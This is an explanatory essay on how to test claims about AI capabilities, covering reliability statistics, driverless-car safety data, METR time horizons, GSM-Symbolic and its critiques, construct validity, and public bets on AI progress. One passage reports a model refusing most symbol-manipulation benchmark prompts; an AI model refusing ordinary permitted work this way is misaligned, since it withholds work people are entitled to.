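Claims about reliability are the hardest to settle because no single result proves or refutes them. A model may fail one item because the question was ambiguous or the scoring program misread its answer. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) therefore treats a single failure as an observation, not a diagnosis, and defines a capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar items.

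### Several attempts, and none that succeed

Suppose a model succeeds on 60% of its attempts at a problem, and the attempts are independent. In five attempts, it fails every time about 1% of the time (0.4^5), so it succeeds at least once about 99% of the time. It succeeds all five times about 8% of the time (0.6^5). A company could truthfully advertise either the 99% or the 8%. The 99% is more relevant to a mathematician who can check proofs herself, since she may need only one good proof in five. A shop that lets the model issue refunds without supervision should pay more attention to the 8%.

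A model that averages 60% on 100 different problems might solve each problem 60% of the time, or it might always solve 60 of them and never solve the other 40. Given five attempts at each problem, it would solve about 99 at least once and about 8 every time in the first case, but the same 60 every time and no others in the second. One attempt per problem can't distinguish these cases, so a prediction about repeated attempts needs data from repeated attempts.

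Suppose a model fails 50 times in a row. If its chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the probability of this is (1 − *p*)^50, which equals 5% when *p* is about 5.8%. Evaluators can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is no higher than about 6%. The rule of three approximates this upper bound as 3/*n* after *n* failures and no successes. Wang and colleagues used it to get their lower threshold of about 2.3% (3/128).

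At a success rate of 6%, 100 attempts would produce at least one success more than 99% of the time. The true rate might still be zero, but 50 failures can't show that it is. This is especially important for dangerous abilities, because an attacker may make many more attempts than the evaluators did.

### How many miles a driverless car needs

By the same reasoning, 50 successes in a row are consistent with a failure rate of up to 6%. This makes it hard to show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers, who have fatal crashes so rarely that even a long record without one proves little.

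In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles it would take to test whether driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If driverless cars had exactly that death rate, the chance that they would cover *n* miles without a death would be (1 − 0.0000000109)^*n*, which falls to 5% at 275 million miles. A fleet would therefore have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

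A real fleet is likely to be involved in some deaths, and its developer will usually want to show that it is safer than human drivers, not just as safe. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% lower than the human rate, Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing the difference with 95% confidence. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take only about 161 million miles.

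Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has now passed that figure. Its data cover about 271 million miles in five American cities up to the end of June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths, regardless of who was at fault. It puts the differences at 841 and 55 crashes, which implies that its cars had roughly 185 crashes with injuries where people would have had about 1,025, and three serious ones where people would have had 58. Luck can't plausibly explain gaps of that size. If Waymo has estimated the human figures correctly, its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers would on the same roads.

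The claim about deaths is less secure. Waymo's 271 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's minimum, which applies only to a fleet with no deaths. With one death, the minimum would rise to about 435 million. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. A fall in deaths is likely, but this is inferred from the fall in serious crashes. Waymo says it drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At 4 million a week, it would need over 50 years to reach 11 billion miles. If its cars halved the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require only about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo would reach in roughly four years.

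Results for single cities are weaker still. CleanTechnica reports that Waymo had no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in Atlanta through March 2026, while human drivers would have had about 1.2 over the same distance. But average human drivers would also have none about 30% of the time.

"As safe as people" also doesn't specify which people, or where. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped, as Quartz (2026) notes. Some critics in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think the comparison mainly shows that automatic emergency braking works. If so, comparing Waymo's cars with the average driver can't show whether they are safer than an attentive person in a new car.

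The human crash rate depends on judgement, because people don't report every crash to the police. Clubic reports that Waymo applies a 32% correction for unreported injury crashes. Without it, Waymo's reduction would still be above 70%, so the correction can't account for most of the difference. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* describes a different approach by researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. They read federal reports of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and estimated that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. Over about 50 million Waymo miles in four cities, they found an injury-crash rate 81% below that of human drivers, very close to Waymo's own result. In Austin the overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, but they warned that the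 sample was small.

### METR's time horizon

The mile is an obvious unit of exposure for driverless cars, but there is no such obvious unit for a model that writes software. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, proposes using the time a skilled person would need for the same task. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured this way, at which METR expects it to have a 50% chance of success.

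This is an operational definition, one that defines a term by the procedure and threshold that determine whether it applies. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, that take people anywhere from a few seconds to many hours. It times skilled people on them or estimates how long they would need, then runs the model on each task several times and records how often it succeeds. It fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time, and finds the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

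The choice of a 50% success rate makes a large difference to the horizon. In the 2025 paper, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released by Anthropic that February, had a 50% horizon of about an hour but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. Later models have much longer horizons. These two figures happen to fit a simple curve, in which the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is about 60/(60 + *t*). That gives 50% for an hour-long task, 80% for a 15-minute task and 20% for a four-hour task. By the same formula, the model would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about 36 seconds or less. One person could therefore cite this curve to claim that the model does hour-long work, and another could cite it to claim that the model can be trusted only with very short tasks.

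A 50% time horizon of one hour predicts that a model will succeed at about half of new, similar tasks that take a person an hour. This prediction is easy to refute, since the model should succeed at about 20 of 40 such tasks, and only 5 successes would count strongly against it. The model may finish much faster than a person, and it might always succeed at half of the tasks and never at the rest, rather than have an even chance on each. High reliability is much harder to demonstrate. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, it takes about 300 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time.

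### Is the scaling hypothesis falsifiable?

The scaling hypothesis is the idea that AI systems become more capable as developers use more computing power to train them. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) argues that people use the name for two different claims, only one of which can be refuted.

The weak version is that test loss is proportional to *C*^*k*, a power law in which *C* is the compute and *k* is a negative constant. Test loss measures how badly a model predicts data that its developers held back from training. In early studies, *k* was between −0.07 and −0.35, depending on the task. If *k* is −0.1, ten times as much compute reduces the loss by about 21%. A developer who used ten times as much compute and saw no improvement would have strong evidence against the weak version.

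The strong version is that as loss falls, new abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin consider this the more important claim, because people care about scaling for what it will let models do. But it leaves open which abilities will appear and when, so if a larger model has no new abilities, a defender can say they will come with the next one. Many researchers connect the two versions by assuming that a model can predict text very well only if it has learned how the world that produced the text works. Even if that is true, we can't use it to predict which task a model will master next.

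Some of the suddenness may come from how researchers score the answers. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues on arithmetic in the GPT models. The models seemed to acquire the ability abruptly when the researchers counted only completely correct answers, but the jump disappeared when they measured how far each answer was from the correct one. Similarly, as success on each step of the five-step problem rises steadily from 30% to 70%, success on the whole problem rises from nearly 0% to about 17%.

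Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to predict exactly which abilities will emerge and to register those predictions in advance. That would make the strong version falsifiable, but a less demanding prediction would too. A life insurer, for example, can make a falsifiable prediction about how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, a believer in the strong version could list 50 tasks on which today's best model succeeds less than 5% of the time. She could then predict that a model trained with ten times as much compute will succeed more than half the time on at least ten of them, without saying which ten. Her prediction would be false if the model did so on fewer than ten.

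## Choosing a test on which the rival views disagree

A precise prediction may not help two people settle an argument. Suppose a new model answers 95 of 100 school mathematics questions correctly. Ben thinks it recalls these questions, or others very like them, from its training text. Ada thinks it works out each answer by a procedure it can apply to any numbers. Both could have predicted this score, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and neither has a reason to change their mind.

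Ada and Ben need a test on which they expect different results. If one question asks for the price of 4 pens at $3 each, they can change the 4 to a 7, which makes it hardly any harder for a pupil. A model that recalls the old question may still answer $12, while a model that multiplies will answer $21.

### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made changes like this on a large scale. They started from GSM8K, a public collection of more than 8,000 word problems that require only basic arithmetic. They turned 100 of these problems into templates by replacing the names and numbers with variables, and added conditions, such as requiring the answer to be a whole number. They then generated 50 new versions from each template, for a total of 5,000 questions, and tested 25 models.

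They also made some questions longer. In one original question, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A longer version lowers the price to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes, so the hour costs $24. The longest adds a 25% discount on bills over $10, which brings the cost to $18.

"GSM-Symbolic" tested models on maths problems with added clauses that sound relevant but don't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

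The table shows the percentage of questions that six of the models answered correctly.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
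| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 8.9 | 11.2 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that current language models "are not capable of genuine logical reasoning" and instead imitate reasoning steps from their training data. Some of their published figures look like copying errors and deserve little weight. For instance, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version have different scores on the original questions (61% and 74%) but identical averages and spreads on the new ones.

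### What drop did each account predict?

If Ben means that a model stores questions together with their answers, he should expect it to fail nearly every question with new numbers. GPT-4o got 94.9% of them right, which refutes that view. Mirzadeh and colleagues hold a weaker version, in which a model matches the question to solution steps it has seen, including fairly abstract ones. This version predicts some drop in accuracy, but they didn't say beforehand how large it should be, so a drop of 12 points and GPT-4o's drop of 0.1 both fit it.

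Ada should expect no drop in accuracy from new names and at most a small one from new numbers, since a model can choose the right operations and still make arithmetic mistakes. The smaller drops fit her account well, but Phi-2's drop counts against it unless arithmetic mistakes explain that drop too.

The longer questions are a poor test because both accounts predict a drop in accuracy. A model that reasons throughout still has more chances to slip when a problem has more steps. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster as they added clauses. Phi-3-mini kept 79% of its successes after one extra clause (accuracy fell from 80.7% to 63.4%), but only 59% of those after the second. A constant error rate per step would explain this only if the second clause added more steps than the first. It may have, since the model must compare the bill with $10 and then apply the discount.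 Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that one clause doesn't always add one step.

Adding irrelevant clauses separates the accounts much better. A model that has learned to turn every number into an operation will subtract the small kiwis, while one that understands the question won't. GPT-4o's drop from 94.9% to 63.1% is therefore the strongest evidence in the study for Ben, provided the clauses really were irrelevant.

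### Were the drops real?

Phi-3.5-mini scored 88% on the original questions and averaged 82.1% on the new versions. If we treat the 100 originals as a random sample, chance alone could move a score of 88% by six points in either direction. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a statistical test that treats the 88% as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025) that both scores are uncertain, and that many of the reported differences are not statistically significant when this is taken into account.

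Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that this follows from their critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They compare a model to a pupil who can do primary-school mathematics but not secondary-school mathematics. On a test with ten questions of each kind, the pupil scores 10 out of 20 every time. Likewise, they argue, a true reasoner who answers a question correctly should still answer it correctly when a name in it is changed. They found that Gemma 2 9B, a small model from Google, didn't behave like this. But real pupils don't either, because they sometimes misread a question or miscalculate. Mirzadeh and colleagues think that people vary very little on such easy questions, but they didn't test any people.

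Their best statistical evidence comes from the models as a group. Of the 25, 21 scored higher on the original questions than they did on average on the new versions. If each model independently had an even chance of scoring higher or lower on the originals, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 trials. But the results weren't independent, because every model answered the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to be slightly easier than the new versions, almost all the models would do worse on the new ones.

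*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) found that the original problems were slightly easier in at least one respect, because the new versions contain larger numbers. The paper retested 20 of the models with a method that estimates the difficulty of each template separately, so that 50 versions of one problem don't count as 50 independent problems. Performance changed significantly in only eight models, and in four of those the change was no longer significant after accounting for the size of the numbers. The other models may still have had a small drop, because 100 templates are too few to detect one. All 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about larger ones.

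Długosz and colleagues then asked the eight models to write a short program for each problem, and had a computer run it. Phi-2's drop disappeared, which suggests that it could set up the problems but struggled with the arithmetic. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, the only explanation the researchers could find was that these models were reproducing patterns from their training data. Ada may therefore be right about Phi-2 and Ben about Gemma 2 9B, and what language models do when they solve a problem may differ from one model to another.

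### Were the clauses irrelevant?

Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, did not release the questions with irrelevant clauses. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on LessWrong, describes an attempt to recreate them. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable questions, which GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 answered. Their scores fell about as much as models' scores had in 2024. But GPT-5.5 checked whether each added clause was irrelevant, and only 117 of the 945 questions passed. On those 117, the models' scores fell by at most two points, and none of the drops was distinguishable from zero.

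In one rejected clause, the goods were on sale for €12 each last month, which makes it somewhat unclear which price to use. An accepted clause offers a discount on purchases of 50 or more, but the customer is buying fewer. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* concludes that models reasonably guess that details mentioned in a question are meant to be used.

This is a good objection to the size of the original drop, but it doesn't explain every mistake. Small kiwis still belong in the count. In another 2024 example, the question is what Liam should pay *now*, with a note that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview calculated his bill from last year's prices. The check may also have removed too many questions, because a language model judging which clauses are clearly irrelevant may reject the ones that confuse language models. GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the questions, while Claude Opus, used as a second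 checker, kept about 36%, so the line between clearly irrelevant clauses and the rest was far from clear.

Testing people could settle this better than testing another model. If most pupils also subtract the small kiwis, the question is misleading or pupils don't reason about it either. A well-known French experiment from around 1980 gives some reason to expect mistakes. Researchers told 97 young pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. More than three quarters calculated an answer from the two numbers. That question has no answer, so it isn't the same test, but the result shows that children too can do arithmetic with numbers without asking what they mean.

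### Newer models on altered problems

The best recent models handle many alterations well. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) tested models on problems from AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, after rearranging the text in 13 ways. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by about half for two smaller open models. It also fell by 52% for Claude Opus 4.6, which refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. Because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem, we can't use that 52% drop to decide between recall and procedure.

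Other alterations still lower scores. *GSM-SEM* (2026) changed the people, objects and relationships in school math problems but kept the calculations and answers the same. All 14 models it tested did worse, with an average drop of 28% in the strictest version. Memorized answers probably don't explain the drop, because a memorized answer would still be correct. Reliance on familiar wording is a better explanation, although a rewritten problem may also be harder to read. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's o3 tried to use the numbers in irrelevant sentences.

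An unchanged average can also be misleading. According to *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), irrelevant context changed GPT-5.5's average score by no more than half a point, but individual answers flipped. If four right answers in 100 become wrong and four wrong ones become right, the average stays the same. An ideal reasoner would flip no answers. A model may flip some even when it gets the identical question twice, so researchers need to measure that rate before they attribute flips to the added text.

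### Construct validity

Larger numbers and misleading clauses both raise the question of what a score measures. Psychologists call something they can't observe directly, such as reasoning or shyness, a "construct", and they have studied for decades how to tell whether a test measures it. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. The main kinds of construct validity are easiest to see in a test of mathematical reasoning.

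| Kind of validity | What the test needs |
|---|---|
| Face | It looks like a test of mathematical reasoning |
| Content | It covers all the important parts of the ability, not just arithmetic |
| Ecological | Its problems resemble those that people need to solve outside the test |
| Predictive | Its scores predict how well a model will do later, for instance on a company's accounts |
| Convergent | Models that do well on it also do well on other tests of mathematical reasoning |
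| Discriminant | Its scores don't simply follow those on tests of something else, such as typing answers in the right format |
| Criterion | Its scores agree with a measure that people already trust |

GSM8K has good face validity. If a model fails the altered questions because it can't multiply large numbers, those questions have poor discriminant validity as a test of reasoning, because they also measure arithmetic.

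Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often the designers of language-model tests deal with such problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for words such as "benchmark" and "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini narrowed these to 522. A team of 29 experts read them, kept 445 that introduced a new test or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

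Bean and colleagues found that 78% of the papers defined the ability they were testing, but almost half of those definitions were for contested terms. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity. About a third compared models with people, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when they compared results. At least 39% chose some or all of their questions because they were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of taking questions from AIME. Because AIME doesn't allow calculators, its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle awkward ones.

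These figures describe what designers reported, and a test can be valid even if its designers never defended its validity. Some judgements were also difficult, and two experts who reviewed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Other reviewers could have found a different share of contested definitions, but they probably would have found a similarly low share of papers with statistical tests.

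### A theory of the ability, or a model of the scores?

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) argues that researchers should work out what an ability is related to before they write a test for it. A map of these relations is called a nomological network, an idea that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. The network for human reasoning links it to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence or judging a syllogism, and to neighbouring abilities, such as working memory. If scores on a supposed test of reasoning don't correlate with any of these, the test probably measures something else.

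Freiesleben prefers this account to two others. On the causal account, a test is valid only if the ability really exists and causes the scores, which nobody can yet show for reasoning in a language model. On the inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score, but this account says little about what reasoning is. He acknowledges that his preferred account also has a weakness, because the best network describes people, and abilities that go together in people may not go together in a model.

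*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) instead infers abilities from test scores. Psychologists often do this with factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden abilities that would explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. But larger language models do better on almost everything, so the ability that factor analysis finds may be little more than size. Computer scientists predict scores directly from size, but their methods ignore measurement error. Kearns combines the two approaches in a model where size affects abilities, and abilities produce scores with some error. On results from a public leaderboard, this model fitted better than ordinary factor analysis and predicted scores on unseen tests more accurately than the size-based method.

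Each proposal makes up for a weakness in the other. Kearns's method can find a hidden factor behind several mathematics tests but can't identify it. The factor might be reasoning, the ability to read long questions, or exposure to the same textbooks, and we need a theory like Freiesleben's to suggest how to tell these apart. But a network of correlations might seem to confirm a theory when model size alone explains the correlations. Kearns also hopes that many imperfect tests will together give a good estimate. They will if their errors are independent, but not if the same fault, such as contamination, inflates most of the scores.

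Ada and Ben could compare how models of about the same size score on GSM8K and on newly written problems. Ada expects the same models to do well on both. Ben expects some models to score much higher than others on GSM8K because they have seen more of it, but no higher on the new problems.

### The Winograd Schema Challenge

A test that separates two views when it is written can stop separating them later. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Its questions come in pairs. One asks what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". The answer is the trophy, but it becomes the suitcase if "big" is changed to "small". People find this easy because they know about trophies and suitcases. Levesque and his colleagues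 chose the questions so that statistics from a large body of text would be of little help, and so they expected a system without common sense to do little better than guessing.

In a 2016 competition based on the Winograd Schema Challenge, the best entry got 58% of the questions right. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2023) recounts that by 2019, language models with extra training on similar questions had passed 90%. That is close to how well people do.

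The result did rule out some simple explanations. A system that ignored the word that changes would give the same answer to both questions in each pair and score exactly 50%. A system that scores 90% must get both questions right in at least 80% of the pairs. But the result didn't settle whether the systems had common sense. The challenge was based on the assumption that text statistics would be of little use in answering the questions, and that assumption failed for systems that had learned from enormous amounts of text. One could conclude that a system can acquire common sense from text, or that the questions had never required much of it, so people on both sides could expect a high score.

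### Designing the test

Ada and Ben can return to the model that scored 95 and design a better test. They begin by listing every explanation of its performance that either of them takes seriously. Besides stored answers and a general procedure, the list should include reliance on familiar solution patterns and difficulty with large numbers, because these two explanations caused the arguments over GSM-Symbolic.

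Next, they write down the score each account predicts for each group of questions. Suppose they have 200 questions, and both expect the model to get 150 of them right. On the other 50, which have new numbers of the same size as the old ones, Ben expects 10 correct answers and Ada expects 45. Over the whole test, Ben predicts 80% and Ada 97.5%. If they discard the 150 questions on which they agree, the predictions become 20% and 90%, which are much easier to tell apart. They might keep ten of the easy questions to check the prompt and the scoring program, because if the model fails those, the cause is probably something other than the new numbers.

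Finally, they give the original and altered questions to a group of pupils, with pencil and paper. If the pupils' score drops from 94% to 80%, a similar drop in the model's score is no evidence that the model lacks something the pupils have. If the pupils stay at 94% and the model falls to 60%, Ada has to explain why the alterations lowered only the model's score.

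## Agreeing in advance what would settle the dispute

Ada and Ben have a test with 50 altered questions. Ada expects the model to get 45 of them right, and Ben expects 10. Suppose it gets 30. If they wrote nothing down beforehand, Ada can say that a system that only recalls old answers could never get 30 new questions right, and Ben can say that a system with a general procedure wouldn't have missed 20. Each may honestly remember having expected something like this. If they had agreed beforehand that 35 or more would count for Ada and 20 or fewer for Ben, both would have to admit that neither had won.

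Written terms also restrict what people can do with the test. Without them, Ada could run it five times and report the best score, and Ben could dismiss the questions the model got right as too easy.

### Double crux

Terms are worth writing only for a question that matters to both people. The Center for Applied Rationality, an American non-profit that teaches reasoning skills, developed a method for finding such a question. A statement is a crux for someone's belief if they would give up the belief after changing their mind about the statement. A double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them.

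Suppose Ada believes that by 2030 a model will be able to do the job of a small company's bookkeeper, and Ben believes it won't. Each lists their reasons and asks of each one whether they would change their mind if it were wrong. Ada mentions that models keep getting cheaper, but she would hold her belief even if prices stopped falling, so price is not a crux. Eventually they consider whether, by the end of 2027, a model will close the company's monthly accounts six times in a row without anyone correcting it. Ada says that if no model can do this by then, she will stop expecting one to do the whole job by 2030. Ben says that if a model can, he will accept her view.

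The new statement, Q, is much easier to test than the original claim, P. Ada accepts that if Q is false, P is false, and Ben accepts that if Q is true, P is true. Once they find out whether Q is true, they will agree about P.

Some disagreements have no double crux. Ben may have five separate reasons for doubting the model, and losing one would make him only slightly less sure. People can still bet, because a bet only requires them to give an event different probabilities. But they may draw different conclusions from the result, so they should also write down what each outcome would show.

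### What good resolution criteria contain

Resolution criteria are the written conditions that decide how a bet or forecast question comes out. For example, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three others made a bet with such criteria in August 2026. According to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill's side wins if real GDP per person in the United States is at least 15% above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak is the highest quarterly figure from at least a year earlier. His side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%.

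The bettors named the exact government data series and agreed on how to handle several cases they might have disputed. They measure growth from the previous peak because output can rebound quickly after a recession, which would look like a boom if they compared it with the year before. They count only humans in the population, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. Because statisticians revise their figures, the bettors will wait for the government's third estimate if the result is between 14.5% and 15.5%, and revisions made after the bet has settled don't affect the outcome. If the government abandons the series, a neutral arbiter decides.

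They haven't chosen the arbiter yet, and doing so may be harder once one side is about to lose. Despite the title, the criteria don't require AI to cause the growth. This omission is probably sensible, because few other things could raise output per person by 15% in a year, and a clause about causes would give the losers something to argue about.

Criteria for capabilities are harder to write. Ren and Khoja (2025), in *Predictions on AI (2026–2060)*, predict that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to rewrite a major program of more than 500,000 lines from C into Rust and pass all of the project's existing tests. They also give an 85% chance that by the end of 2027 AI systems will write "cogent, persuasive legal briefs without hallucinating any cases", but they don't specify who has to find the briefs persuasive or how many in a row must be free of invented cases.

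### The Marcus–Brundage bet

Ren and Khoja's wording for legal briefs matches a task in an earlier bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms on 30 December 2024 in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI systems can perform at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027.

| Task | Definite requirement | What the judges must decide |
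|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film | Summarise it without inventing events | Whether the system knows when to laugh |
| Follow a new novel | Answer questions about plot and character | Which inferences are clear to ordinary people |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | No invented facts | Whether they match those in the *New York Times* |
| Learn almost any new video game | Within minutes or hours | Which games to use, and what "the basics" are |
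| Write legal briefs | No invented cases | Whether they are persuasive |
| Write bug-free code | More than 10,000 lines | How often is "reliably", and how hard to look for bugs |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Little or no human involvement | Literary merit |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Little or no human involvement | Dramatic merit |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Little or no human involvement | Scientific importance |
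| Convert published proofs into a form a computer can check | All 20 of 20 papers | Which papers to use |

The mathematics task is the most sharply defined. Verdicts on the books and screenplays depend almost entirely on taste. Judging a discovery takes expertise, and even experts can take decades to agree on its importance. Brundage needs eight tasks, so even if AI systems do the other seven, he still needs one of the three prize-level tasks: the books, the screenplays or the discovery.

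Marcus and Brundage dealt with this vagueness by giving a panel of judges broad discretion. The judges may consult anyone and take months to decide. They should ask whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost (the terms suggest about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work per task). Brundage therefore doesn't lose a task just because nobody found it worth attempting. But the judges may have to guess how an attempt would have gone, and two reasonable panels could guess differently. The judges also have to decide how much a system may be tailored to each task, since ten completely separate systems wouldn't count.

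The mathematics task originally covered "arbitrary" proofs, so Marcus could have dismissed any number of successes by finding one proof that the system couldn't convert. Marcus and Brundage changed the task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who had devised it. The test now uses 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and their proofs may rely only on results that are already in formal libraries or within a few pages' reading of them (the exact number of pages is still "TBA"). This makes the task easier, but a system must still convert all 20 papers, and one that converts 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

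### What the odds reveal

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Let *p* be the probability that Brundage wins. His average gain is 2,000*p* − 20,000(1 − *p*), which is zero when *p* is 10/11, or about 91%. If he cares only about the money, he should accept these terms only if he is at least that confident of winning.

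The same calculation reveals very little about Marcus's confidence. He gains on average whenever *p* is below 91%, so he could accept the bet whether he thought Brundage's chance was 2% or 80%. Marcus and Brundage later added a note warning readers not to infer Marcus's confidence from the odds. Early in 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, Marcus's charity would gain about $16,000 on average.

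Both men also promised to donate their own stake whoever wins, so the loser gives up only the choice of charity. The break-even point is still 91%, but being wrong is less painful, so Brundage's stake is weaker evidence of his confidence than it would be if he paid the $20,000 only when he lost.

### Where the ten tasks stand

The bet has more than a year to run. Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. Taylor graded this as correct in *2025 in AI predictions*, a review posted on LessWrong. She thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not four of the ten.

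AI has made progress since then, especially in mathematics. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026) reported in August that AI agents had settled more than a dozen open questions with proofs or counterexamples verified by formal proof checkers. A system that can do this has much of what it needs to convert published proofs, although it must also follow somebody else's argument faithfully. The results could also start a dispute about another task, because mathematics has no Nobel Prize and the judges would have to decide whether an important theorem counts.

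The evidence on video games is mixed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026 after several months of play, and its Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours in June. Both games are decades old and have many player-written guides, so these results don't show that a model can master a new game in a few hours. The newsletter Planned Obsolescence found no agent that could match a top player with 50 hours' practice at the newer *Slay the Spire 2*. It also described AI agents' writing as still poor, which is a bad sign for the books and screenplays. If the writing doesn't improve, Brundage will probably need a scientific discovery to win.

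### Alexander's bet on image models

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, has already won a bet of this kind. In June 2022, image models often mixed up the parts of a scene. When a user asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, the astronaut might get the lipstick. Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve this. A commenter called Vitor thought the failure showed that the models lacked an internal model of the world.

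Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms of Alexander's bet. On 1 June 2025, Alexander and his opponent would give the best available model five prompts, such as "Pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball", and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three of the prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail. If the two disagreed, the writer Gwern would judge.

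Three months later, Alexander claimed in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Imagen did not produce images of people, so he had replaced them with robots. He accepted the robot farmer partly because it wore a little hat. Readers objected, and workers at Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, checked the pictures. They accepted only the cat in a top hat, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

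| Date | Model | Prompts passed, by Alexander's count | By another count |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | – |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | – | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | 4 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | – |

The December 2024 count of four comes from the LessWrong post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*. Even "correct in every detail" left room for argument. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) asked whether a model would win to the satisfaction of Edwin Chen, who ran Surge AI. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but it didn't happen. They had to predict both what models could draw and how strict Chen would be.

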